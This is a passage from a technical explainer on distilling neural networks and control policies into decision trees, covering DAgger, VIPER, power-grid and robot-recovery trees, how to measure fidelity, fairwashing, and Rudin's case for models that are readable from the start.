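| Tree over object-part filters | Explanations in terms of heads and feet instead of pixels | What each filter responds to, and that the network was retrained |
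| Neural-backed tree | The network's own features in place of raw inputs | What the classes on each side of a split have in common |
| Tree recovered from hidden units | A faster search for a tree that the network has already learned | The assumptions behind the search, but the splits are ordinary |
| Tree regularisation | A smaller tree for a given fidelity | That the explanation applies only to the retrained network |
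| Regional trees | Detail where the network needs it | Which region a case belongs to, and one tree per region |
| Local tree | A simple rule for one decision | How the copies were made, and that the rule may fail for other cases |
| LIMEtree | Consistent explanations of several classes | A list of class probabilities in every leaf |
| Neural decision tree in LIME | A closer local fit than an ordinary tree | Gradual splits, contributions from several leaves and variation between runs |

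## Decision trees distilled from control policies and language-model agents

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation, or state, a system can be in. Many neural networks compute policies, for example to steer simulated cars, switch equipment on power grids or choose a stuck robot's next action. A developer can distil such a network in the usual way, by recording states and the network's actions in them, then fitting a tree to these recordings. However, each action changes the next input, which does not happen with loan decisions. One wrong action by the tree can therefore lead to a state that the network would have avoided and that may be unlike any in the recordings.

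### How small errors add up

Suppose a tree picks the network's action in 98 per cent of recorded states. If its errors are independent, the chance of getting through 50 steps without a disagreement is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Over 200 steps it is less than 2 per cent. A single disagreement may be harmless, so what happens after it matters more. As long as the tree stays in familiar states, it should disagree about once in 50 steps (50 × 0.02). If the first disagreement instead leads somewhere unfamiliar, and the tree then picks the wrong action at every later step, the expected number of wrong steps is about 19:

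$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} \left(1 - 0.98^t\right) \approx 19$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound on how much worse an imitator can perform than its expert. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because a mistake can occur at any step and increase the loss at all later steps.

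Recording more of the expert's behaviour doesn't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a video game by imitating a human driver. The kart kept falling off the track however many laps they recorded, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained to imitate it often got stuck right up against one.

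Trees that closely match their networks can still behave well. The drone-control trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* matched their networks in 97.9 per cent of recorded states. A worst-case formula adds the 2.1 per cent error for each of 200 steps, which gives an upper limit of 4.2 on the collision probability. This limit is useless because no probability exceeds 1. In 10,000 simulated episodes with the networks in control, however, the collision rate was 0.2 per cent, close to the 0.3 per cent calculated for the trees. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was dangerously close. The figures for capturing every target differed more, at 48.2 per cent for the networks and 43.8 per cent for the trees.

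### Letting the tree act

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For a tree, it works as follows:

1. Run the original network, record the states it reaches and its actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree act and record the states that it reaches.
3. Run the network on each of those states to find out which action it would have taken, and add these answers to the data.
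4. Fit a new tree to all the data so far and return to step 2. After enough rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The error rate ε is now measured on states that the imitator itself reaches, and the limit on the extra cost becomes roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *u* is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as *T* if one wrong action ends the run, in which case the guarantee is no better than before. The method also requires a simulator or another setting where a bad tree can act without doing damage.

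Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to trees and made it concentrate on states where a mistake is expensive. Their method, VIPER, uses the network's estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward after action *a* in state *s*. With $f(s)$ for the action that the network takes, each recorded state gets the weight

$$w(s) = Q(s, f(s)) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

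VIPER then draws training examples in proportion to these weights. If the network's action is worth 10 and the worst action is worth 9.8, the weight is 0.2. If the worst action is worth 0, the weight is 10, so VIPER draws that state 50 times as often. DAgger's guarantee does not cover trees because it assumes a kind of loss function that trees lack. Bastani and colleagues therefore present VIPER as a heuristic.

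In the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree needed 769 nodes to win every point, while a DAgger tree needed 7,967. VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that when no tree approximates the expert well, the extracted policy performs poorly. A tree can instead be optimised directly for reward, without imitating a network. *SPOT* (2025) describes this as notoriously difficult, because the optimisation has to account for how each action changes later states.

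### A tree that runs a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a neural network that controls a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. The network relieves overloaded lines by choosing among 219 actions, such as moving equipment from one busbar (a shared connection point inside a substation) to another. They recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so that quiet periods would not dominate the data. For each state, they drew three actions at random according to the network's probabilities.

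They fitted a tree, which reached its cap of 100 leaves at a depth of 18, and a forest of 100 larger trees. The table shows how often each model's action was the network's first choice, or among its top three, in test states:

| Model | Nodes | First choice | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 93.8% |

Surprisingly, the forest agrees less than the small tree, even though it is more flexible. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the random labels are responsible, because the same state can appear with different actions, and the small tree predicts the most common one while the forest blends them.

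The tree's 78.3 per cent agreement with the network should also be compared with a baseline. One leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always gives the same action, a reconfiguration of substation 8. The other leaves cover 10.4 per cent, so at least 67.9 of the 78.3 points must come from that leaf. If the test states have the same distribution, a tree that always chose this action would match the network at least 67.9 per cent of the time, more often than the forest does. However, the published drawing shows only the top three levels, and this calculation fails if the "leaf" is really a branch that the drawing cuts short. The 99.9 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the network strongly favours two actions in these states.

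Dmitruka and Freivalds then let each model run the grid for 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks of simulated time:

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Episodes lasting three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Network | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree differed from the network's first choice in more than a fifth of test states, yet it ran the grid better. One likely reason is that the network had not finished learning and picked its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Running the network so that it always took its first choice would show how much of the gain comes from removing this randomness. The tree and the forest differed by 15 points in agreement but survived for almost exactly the same number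 of steps, so agreement on recorded states was a poor predictor of performance. Average reward can also miss problems. In one episode, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit.

An engineer can check one of the tree's decisions by following at most 18 tests. The first tests are about which busbar a piece of equipment is on, which is how operators think about switching. Reading all 100 rules would be slow but possible. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not test the tree with operators, so the study does not show whether anyone could predict its actions after reading it.

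### Explaining the network or replacing it

The power-grid tree explains the network poorly because it often picks a different action and relies on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured which inputs mattered and found that the network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on the busbar connections. Such measurements are uncertain when inputs are correlated, but an engineer who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would probably be misled.

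If the tree replaces the network, the path through the tree explains each action exactly, because the tree computes the action. Fidelity to the network no longer matters, and the developer has to evaluate the tree's own performance. The explanation can still be incomplete, since the path shows which tests led to an action but not why that action relieves the line. If a second network computes the tree's inputs from camera images, that step also remains unexplained.

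The tree that best describes a network may not be the one that best replaces it, as an example from Bastani and colleagues shows. In their example, a network steers an agent left along a corridor and through the last door to a prize of 30. One tree always moves the agent left. It agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, so the agent walks past the door and earns nothing. Another tree always moves the agent right. It disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but the agent reaches a prize worth just under 30 at the other end. Although the first tree describes the network much better, the second is a much better replacement and has a lower value of the loss behind VIPER.

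Faults do not carry over reliably either. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified game of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in test games. A formal check then found a fault that the network did not have: from a starting position near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree, and a second check proved that the repaired tree never loses under the stated limits on the ball's speed. This is a strong result if the tree is used in place of the network. But anyone using the original tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network didn't have, and the proof doesn't show whether the network has others.

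A developer can also replace only part of a system with readable rules. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), rules with non-overlapping conditions determine which of several learned policies acts. The rules explain exactly why a given policy was in control, but not why it took a particular action.

### Pruning a policy tree

Once the tree is a replacement, a developer can shrink it and check the effect on reward directly. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started from trees of up to 1,024 leaves, distilled from networks for standard control tasks. They compared three ways of pruning. One limits the depth, and another turns a node into a leaf when nearly all its examples have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, removes the nodes that the tree uses least often while it runs. After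 each removal, the program runs the smaller tree and accepts it only if its reward is at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{previous}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{original}} - \Delta\big)$$

where Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step and Φ is a fixed floor. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first pruned tree must earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182, and the requirement can keep falling until it reaches 160. When a removal fails, the program splits the batch of nodes in half and tries each half separately.

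These are some of the trees from a task in which the policy lands a spacecraft:

| Leaves | 1,024 | 126 | 116 | 32 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean reward** | 236.5 | 163.5 | 137.9 | 206.4 | 185.3 |
| **Standard deviation** | 95.5 | 149.8 | 164.4 | 91.0 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves earned 78 per cent of the network's reward, compared with 90 per cent for the tree with 1,024 leaves. The 32-leaf tree also did better than the one with 116 leaves, so it can be worth pruning further even after the reward has dropped. But the rewards vary widely, and choosing the best of many sizes favours lucky results, so the chosen tree needs to be tested again on new episodes. Average reward is also a poor measure of how well a tree handles rare events. A node that prevents a crash once in a thousand episodes would look dispensable because it is rarely used and barely affects the average.

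Pruning cannot recover performance lost during distillation. On two harder tasks, the unpruned trees scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and 1,815 against 3,917. Ringer and Tokic also measured readability only by the number of leaves, but their distillation method, from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), allows splits that combine several features, which can make a small tree harder to read. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that no type of policy, trees included, gave the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task.

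### Trees taught by language models

A language model can also act as a controller, but querying it at every step is slow and expensive. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a decision tree as program code for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. One part of the tree predicts what the partner will do, and the other chooses an action. The model reads a record of each trial game and revises the branches that caused trouble, and the system keeps a revision only if the score does not fall. The finished tree runs without the model. Its reward was 35.4 per cent above the average of the other methods, although that average includes weak ones. Compared with the best other method in each of ten settings, its reward was about 4 to 9 per cent higher in eight and lower in two.

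Running rules as code can also make them more effective. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), a language model extracted 62 rules from records of expert decisions. Models given the rules as text chose the right action 69.2 per cent of the time, about the same as without them (70.3 per cent). The same rules, run as a Python program with no model calls, scored between 76.8 and 79.6 per cent on three benchmarks.

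In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) build the tree while it is in use. Their simulated warehouse robot sometimes freezes in front of an obstacle that its planner did not know about. Every two seconds, a supervisor reads a status report and chooses whether to replan the route, wait, turn, resume, call a human or do nothing. The tree learns from a language model, GPT-6 Luna, and takes about 6 microseconds to answer, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the model.

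Suppose the teacher answers "wait" when the robot is moving, is not already waiting, and has a pedestrian on its route. The system stores a rule with those three conditions and treats it as trusted once the teacher has confirmed it in two separate episodes. If the teacher gives a different answer to a report that the rule covers, the system deepens the tree by splitting the rule at the first feature on which the two reports differ, such as whether the pedestrian is approaching. After repeated contradictions, the system stops letting the tree decide that kind of report.

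At each decision, the tree applies a trusted rule if it has one for the current state and otherwise defers to the teacher, except that a fixed safeguard takes over after three recoveries without a metre of progress. As in DAgger, the teacher labels states that arise while the tree is acting. But the system stops consulting the teacher wherever a trusted rule applies, so the teacher's labels cannot correct that rule.

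To test whether a recovery was needed, the system simulates the episode again with that recovery replaced by "do nothing". The recovery counts as needed if the robot now fails or arrives clearly later, and as harmful if it now succeeds or arrives clearly sooner. The system retires a rule after ten unnecessary or harmful recoveries, provided that almost none of the rule's recoveries were needed. The waiting rule looked successful because the robot always started moving again once the pedestrian had passed. The replays showed that the waits were not needed, and the system retired the rule by the sixth episode in all three runs of the experiment.

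After 200 training layouts, Ceder and colleagues tested the trees without the teacher. A correct ending means that the robot reached its goal, or called a human when no route existed:

| Supervisor | Correct endings, 20 held-out layouts | Correct endings, 100 further layouts | Model calls per held-out episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 95 | 0 |
| Language model at every decision | 16.3 | – | 24.6 |
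| Distilled tree | 18.3 | 94.7 | 0 |

During training, calls to the teacher fell from 1.8 per episode over the first 25 layouts to 0.1 over the last 25. Trees grown without the replays got 92 or 93 of the 100 further layouts right, so the replays helped only a little on this measure. The tree did better than its teacher, perhaps partly because the teacher's answers took effect about 1.5 seconds late. The tree's features use the same thresholds as the hand-written rules, which makes its match with those rules less surprising.

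The tree gives an exact reason for each recovery it triggers, but it does not explain the language model, because the system deliberately discards some of the model's answers. Many of the tree's recoveries are also unnecessary. In replays, 41 per cent of those triggered during training were classed as needed, compared with 67 per cent for the hand-written rules. The system can also relearn rules it has retired. When Ceder and colleagues sent the robot through the same layouts repeatedly, the teacher tended to repeat its old answer after a rule had been retired, and in two runs the system relearned the rule on the next visit.

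## Measuring fidelity and its failures

To measure a tree's fidelity, a developer draws inputs from a stated distribution, such as last year's loan applications, and leaves out any that helped to fit the tree. The developer then runs the tree and the network on each input and counts how often they agree. If they agree on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, the 95 per cent interval for the true fidelity is roughly

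$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 94 per cent agreement on 1,000 cases, the interval runs from about 92.5 to 95.5 per cent. The formula fails when there are no disagreements, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true rate of disagreement is $d$, the chance of 1,000 agreements is $(1-d)^{1000}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $d$ is about 0.003. A perfect result on 1,000 cases is therefore consistent with disagreement on up to about 0.3 per cent of inputs.

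Both calculations assume that the test cases were not used to choose the tree. Developers often respond to a poor result by changing the features or the size limit and measuring again. After twenty attempts on the same 1,000 cases, the best result is probably too high, so the final tree needs to be tested on new cases.

### Classes, leaves and trivial surrogates

Suppose the lender's network approves 950 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 50. A "tree" with a single leaf that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95 per cent. The table compares it with a real tree, which the developer fitted to a sample with extra refusals so that it would learn them:

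| Surrogate | Agreement overall | Where the network approves | Where the network refuses | Where the surrogate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single leaf, always "approve" | 95% | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | – |
| Real tree | 94% | 900 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 90 |

The real tree has the lower fidelity, but it is the only one that gives any reason for a refusal. Those reasons are poor, because the network refuses only 40 of the 90 applicants the tree refuses. Measuring agreement by class would not reveal this, since the tree matches 80 per cent of the network's refusals.

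The last column is an example of what *ReasonX* calls fidelity at the leaf, the estimated probability that the network gives the same answer as the leaf an input reaches. Tree-learning programs usually calculate this from the inputs used to grow the tree, which makes the estimate too high. Using fresh inputs avoids this problem, but few of them may reach a given leaf. If 20 test cases reach a leaf and the network agrees on all 20, the true rate of disagreement there could still be 14 per cent.

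Numerical outputs have trivial surrogates too. R squared takes account of them, since a surrogate that always gives the network's average output scores zero. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, propose a different measure:

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|f(x_i) - g(x_i)|}{\max(|f(x_i)|,\,|g(x_i)|)}$$

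If a network's house prices spread evenly from £200,000 to £300,000, a surrogate that always answers £250,000 scores about 0.91 on this measure. A reader who sees only that score will think the surrogate is good. A distilled tree's score is easier to judge when reported next to the scores of a constant surrogate and a tree of the same size trained on the true labels.

### Guarantees from the sample size

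Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculate in advance how many inputs are enough. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the tree's fidelity is at least $1-\varepsilon$ on the distribution that supplied the inputs. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of trees that the program could have produced, and let $k$ be the number of fitting inputs on which the tree may disagree with the model. The required number of inputs, which must also be at least $k/\varepsilon$, is

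$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k$$

Ozaki and colleagues applied this method to four language models of the BERT family. Each sentence gave a person's period of birth, region and occupation, and the model filled a gap with "he" or "she". The formula requires 124 sentences for a fidelity of at least 80 per cent with 90 per cent probability if the tree has three splits and no disagreements, and 546 if it has 18 splits and up to 15 disagreements. The trees split mainly on occupation, and their most frequent rule was "she" for a nurse.

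The formula adds little in this case, because five periods, nine regions and eight occupations make only 360 possible sentences, and running the model on all of them would give the exact fidelity. Ozaki and colleagues also count $n^{22}$ possible trees with $n$ splits. That is too few when $n$ is 18, so their proof would need even larger samples for trees of that size. The 80 per cent target is also low. If a model predicted "she" only for nurses, a tree with a single leaf that always predicted "he" would match it on seven sentences in eight, or 87.5 per cent.

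The guarantee requires large samples because it must cover every tree the program might produce. Testing one finished tree takes far fewer inputs. If its fidelity were below 80 per cent, the chance of it agreeing with the model on 11 fresh inputs in a row would be less than $0.8^{11}$, or about 9 per cent. Eleven agreements therefore support the same claim as the 124 sentences used for fitting. An advance guarantee is mainly useful when fresh inputs are unavailable, but they are usually available when anyone can run the model.

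### Missing what the network does better

A tree can match a network on nearly all cases but differ from it on the ones that made the network worth using. Suppose a simple model trained on the true labels classifies 860 of 1,000 cases correctly and the network classifies 900 correctly. The network corrects 80 of the simple model's errors and makes 40 new ones. A tree with 94 per cent fidelity differs from the network on 60 cases. If all 60 are among the 80 corrections, the tree reproduces only 20 of those corrections, and its accuracy is 84 per cent, compared with the simple model's 86 per cent.

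The warning sign is a surrogate that predicts no better than a model of the same kind trained directly on the true labels. Eshbaugh's surrogate for insurance costs, for example, had high fidelity, but its R squared on the true costs was 0.11 lower than a plain linear model's.

A gap of 0.11 is hard to explain, though. If both linear models are least-squares fits, the surrogate can do worse than the plain model only when the network's errors follow a linear pattern. Adding that pattern back would raise the network's score by the same 0.11, from 0.87 to 0.98. This is exact on the data used for fitting and approximate on new data. Such a large improvement from so simple a repair would be surprising, so the real gap may be smaller than 0.11. The example with 1,000 cases still shows that the problem can occur.

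Where true labels exist, a developer can separately measure how often the network is right and the simple model is wrong. In the example, this would be 25 per cent. The figure matters much more to someone who wants to know what the network has learned about the world than to an auditor who only needs to describe the network's decisions, including the bad ones.

### Fidelity on other inputs

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80 per cent of incomes. He fitted a linear surrogate to it and compared the two on middle incomes and on the two extremes. The errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices:

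| Test inputs | Fidelity (R squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity among the lowest incomes to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour there. A simpler explanation may be that the network's outputs vary less in this group. If their variance is half as large, errors of the same size would reduce R squared from 0.65 to 0.30. Reporting the average difference between the two models' predictions in units of price would show which explanation is right.

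Fidelity is the same at the highest incomes as at middle incomes, but the network is so inaccurate at the highest incomes that the surrogate predicts prices better than the network does. Monitoring only fidelity would not reveal the network's inaccuracy.

A developer can look for this failure by measuring fidelity separately for each group, region or month, and counting how many real cases reach each leaf. The tree Marton and colleagues fitted to invented credit-card clients would have failed both checks. The remedy is to test the tree on the population it will be used on, and to test it again when that population changes. For a controller, that population includes the states its own mistakes lead to.

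### Different samples, different trees

Two trees fitted to different random samples of one network's answers can have the same fidelity but different splits. If each matches a two-class network on 94 per cent of cases, they can disagree with each other on up to 12 per cent. Even when both trees give an applicant the same result, the deciding factor may be her debt in one and her income in the other.

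Distilled trees usually differ between samples when two splits are almost equally good. A small change in the sample determines which split the program picks. That choice affects which inputs reach the nodes below, so the differences grow with depth. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, limit the problem by repeating the search for each split. At each node, their program draws new inputs that satisfy the path so far, runs the original model on them and finds the best single split. It does this about 100 times, then keeps the feature that won most often and that feature's most frequent threshold.

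The counts show how reliable a split is. If debt is chosen 97 times out of 100, a reader can rely on the split. If debt is chosen 52 times and income 48, the tree still tests debt, but the choice is nearly arbitrary.

Lu and Lee prove that a split converges to a single value as the sample grows, provided that there is one best split, the inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole range, and the program searches greedily. An earlier version of the work, *Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022), shows that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so ten times as many inputs should make a threshold about ten times as precise.

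Uniform sampling is the assumption most likely to cause problems, because it includes combinations of feature values that never occur. In a tree that Lu and Lee built for a model of Boston house prices, two branches contained none of the observed houses, and they suggest leaving those branches out. A split can therefore be stable but irrelevant to real cases. Ties between splits are easy to produce with yes-or-no features, although Lu and Lee consider exact ties very rare and say that either choice is then reasonable. In the earlier example with four kinds of applicant, debt and income were equally good splits when judged by classes. Either choice gives the same fidelity, but it changes the reason an applicant would be given.

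Their method also stabilises the tree only for a given model. For Boston house prices, the three most important features in the tree for a random forest were residents' social status, the number of rooms and the natural environment. In the tree for another type of model, a support vector machine, crime replaced the environment in the top three. Lu and Lee suggest that a property consultant could choose between the trees according to the client's main concern. This may help the consultant talk with the client, but a client's interest in crime is not evidence that crime affects prices.

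Repeating every split takes a lot of computation, so Lu and Lee apply the method to the upper splits and let an ordinary program grow the rest. A check that takes less computation is to refit the whole tree on many resampled sets of inputs and record which features it uses each time. Munoz and colleagues include such a measure, called surrogate feature stability. If the features keep changing, the developer should report only the splits that recur.

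### The same answers for different reasons

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's answers match the network's, so even a perfect score does not show how the network reached its answers, as the example with two copies of unit *A* showed. The surrogate may not even use the same inputs as the network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, included race among its inputs and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that uses only age and criminal history. She recommends calling such models "summaries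 of predictions" instead of explanations.

Anyone who can run the original model can check whether the surrogate relies on the same inputs by changing one input and holding the others fixed. If changing the recorded race changes the surrogate's output but never the original's, the surrogate relies on an input that the original ignores. This check covers only inputs, so testing a claim about hidden units requires intervening on those units, even when fidelity is high.

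Rudin's objection is correct about how COMPAS computes its scores, but it doesn't show that COMPAS treats groups equally. A model that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes for one group than for another, and researchers can measure those mistakes without a surrogate by comparing the model's scores with later arrests.

### Surrogates chosen to mislead

When many surrogates have similar fidelity, a company can choose the one that makes its model look best. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term for presenting a surrogate that is fairer than the model it supposedly explains. High fidelity doesn't prevent this. Suppose a lender's network approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that approved 25 fewer men and 25 more women would show no gap, but it could still match the network on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95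 per cent.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how far this can go on four datasets, using several types of model and four measures of unfairness. They found surrogates with less than half the original model's unfairness at these levels of fidelity:

| Dataset | Fidelity above |
|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 96% |
| Census incomes | 92% |
| Credit-card defaults | 90% |
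| COMPAS records | 81% |

The credit-card result is weak evidence because the models' initial gaps were only 1 to 4 percentage points. On the COMPAS records, the gaps were between 14 and 31 points, and narrowing them reduced fidelity more.

Testing the surrogate on a second group of people whom the company doesn't know about rarely exposes the manipulation. A surrogate that looks fair on one random sample usually looks about as fair on another, and its fidelity hardly falls. In one test on census incomes, a misleading surrogate matched the predictions of the network it was built for in 95 per cent of cases, and those of three other types of model in 93 to 95 per cent. A company could therefore keep showing the same surrogate after replacing its model.

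The direction of the disagreements is more revealing than their number. In the lender's case, every woman on whom the models disagree is refused by the network and approved by the surrogate, while the reverse is true for men. Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If the range is wide, the fairness of any one surrogate is no evidence about the original model. They found a wider range on census income data than on the COMPAS records.

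A more direct remedy is to let the auditor choose the data and fit the surrogate. An auditor who can run the network should also calculate the approval gap from the network's own answers, which requires no surrogate. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, reach a similar conclusion about explanations of single decisions. They separate cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. Several different explanations can fit the same decision, so the bank has a reason to choose the one that is hardest to contest. An examiner can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to check more would learn more by testing the decisions themselves.

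The company may still give an auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests a method for finding inconsistencies in the answers. On census data, the method detected one kind of manipulation with 80 per cent probability and another with 57 per cent. That is useful as a deterrent, but an auditor would also want records of real decisions from a source outside the company's control.

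### Whether to use a surrogate at all

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and she concludes that no one can then trust the explanations or the network. If the surrogate always agreed, it could replace the network. Keeping both means having two models to troubleshoot.

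Her argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. She cites three rules that a program learned from Florida records. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, nearly three quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent, and readable models helped the team find errors in the data.

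A lender can run both the tree and the network on each applicant and withhold the tree's explanation when they disagree, which weakens the one-in-ten argument. But a tenth of applicants then get no explanation, and even when the models agree, the tree's reason may differ from the network's. Rudin's conclusion therefore still holds where every applicant is entitled to a correct reason.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the data. Ismail and colleagues' fully readable mixture of experts nearly matched a network on credit scores but was far less accurate on shop sales. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she accepts that one may exist. She also acknowledges that readable models can take considerable expertise and computation to build, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

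Sometimes no readable replacement is possible, as with BERT, because no small tree could do everything that a language model does. A surrogate can still be adequate for a narrow question. Ozaki and colleagues used trees only to describe how the model chooses between two pronouns in one type of sentence.

Surrogates can also help a developer find faults, which is a cooperative use in Bordt and colleagues' sense. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a label for the type of machine. She says a readable model, or even an explanation of the network, would have exposed the problem. Here the surrogate only has to point to a possible fault, because the developer can confirm it by removing the word and running the network again.

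Another reply is that a network can help to produce the readable model. On Boston house prices, Lu and Lee's distilled tree had a mean squared error of 14.9, compared with 24.9 for a tree trained directly on the data and 10.9 for the random forest it was distilled from. The comparison is biased towards distillation, because their tree has large subtrees below the splits people are meant to read, and an optimal tree would have been a stronger competitor than an ordinary one. Accepting this reply also means accepting Rudin's main point, because if the distilled tree is accurate enough to make the decisions, the lender can use it instead of the network.

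Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She acknowledges that applying this rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful problems. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The second rule is easier to defend because it would show how much accuracy the black box adds without assuming the answer. It would also give auditors one of the baselines they need to judge a surrogate.

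## Testing whether people understand the explanation

A developer can measure a surrogate's fidelity without asking anyone to read it. A tree may match a lender's network on 99 per cent of applicants and still be useless to the loan officer. Researchers use "understandable" to mean four things: the explanation is small, people like it, people can use it to predict the model's answers, or people make better decisions with it. Each needs its own measurement, because success on one does not guarantee success on another.

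### Small, liked or useful

A program can measure an explanation's size by counting leaves, tests or conditions, without involving readers. But readers do not always prefer the smaller explanation. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a program suggested changes to trees that participants had written. One participant, who knew the property market, complained that the program's work on house prices was "way too simple". Another objected that the program had dropped the numbers of bathrooms and bedrooms.

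Researchers find out whether people like an explanation by asking them to rate its clarity, ease of use or trustworthiness, but people can give good ratings to explanations they misread. The 2025 version of *LIMEtree* includes a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. They saw explanations of an image classifier's answers for a picture with three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. They were asked, for example, whether the cat raised, lowered or did not affect the classifier's confidence that there was a dog. Participants answered 25 per cent more questions correctly with LIMEtree's tree than with LIME's weights. Yet all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and the tree difficult or very difficult. Eight people are too few to show that the tree is better, but the result is a reason not to rely on ratings.

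Ratings also cannot show which of several explanations is correct. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) found that five methods gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models. Expert educators saw practical value in the explanations but disagreed about which ones to trust.

Simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's answers, is a more direct test, because someone who has misunderstood the model will make wrong predictions. But a loan officer who can predict every refusal may still accept the unjustified ones, so researchers also need to test people's decisions, using cases with known outcomes. They should compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the model's answer, since the answer alone may improve decisions.

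### Running a prediction test

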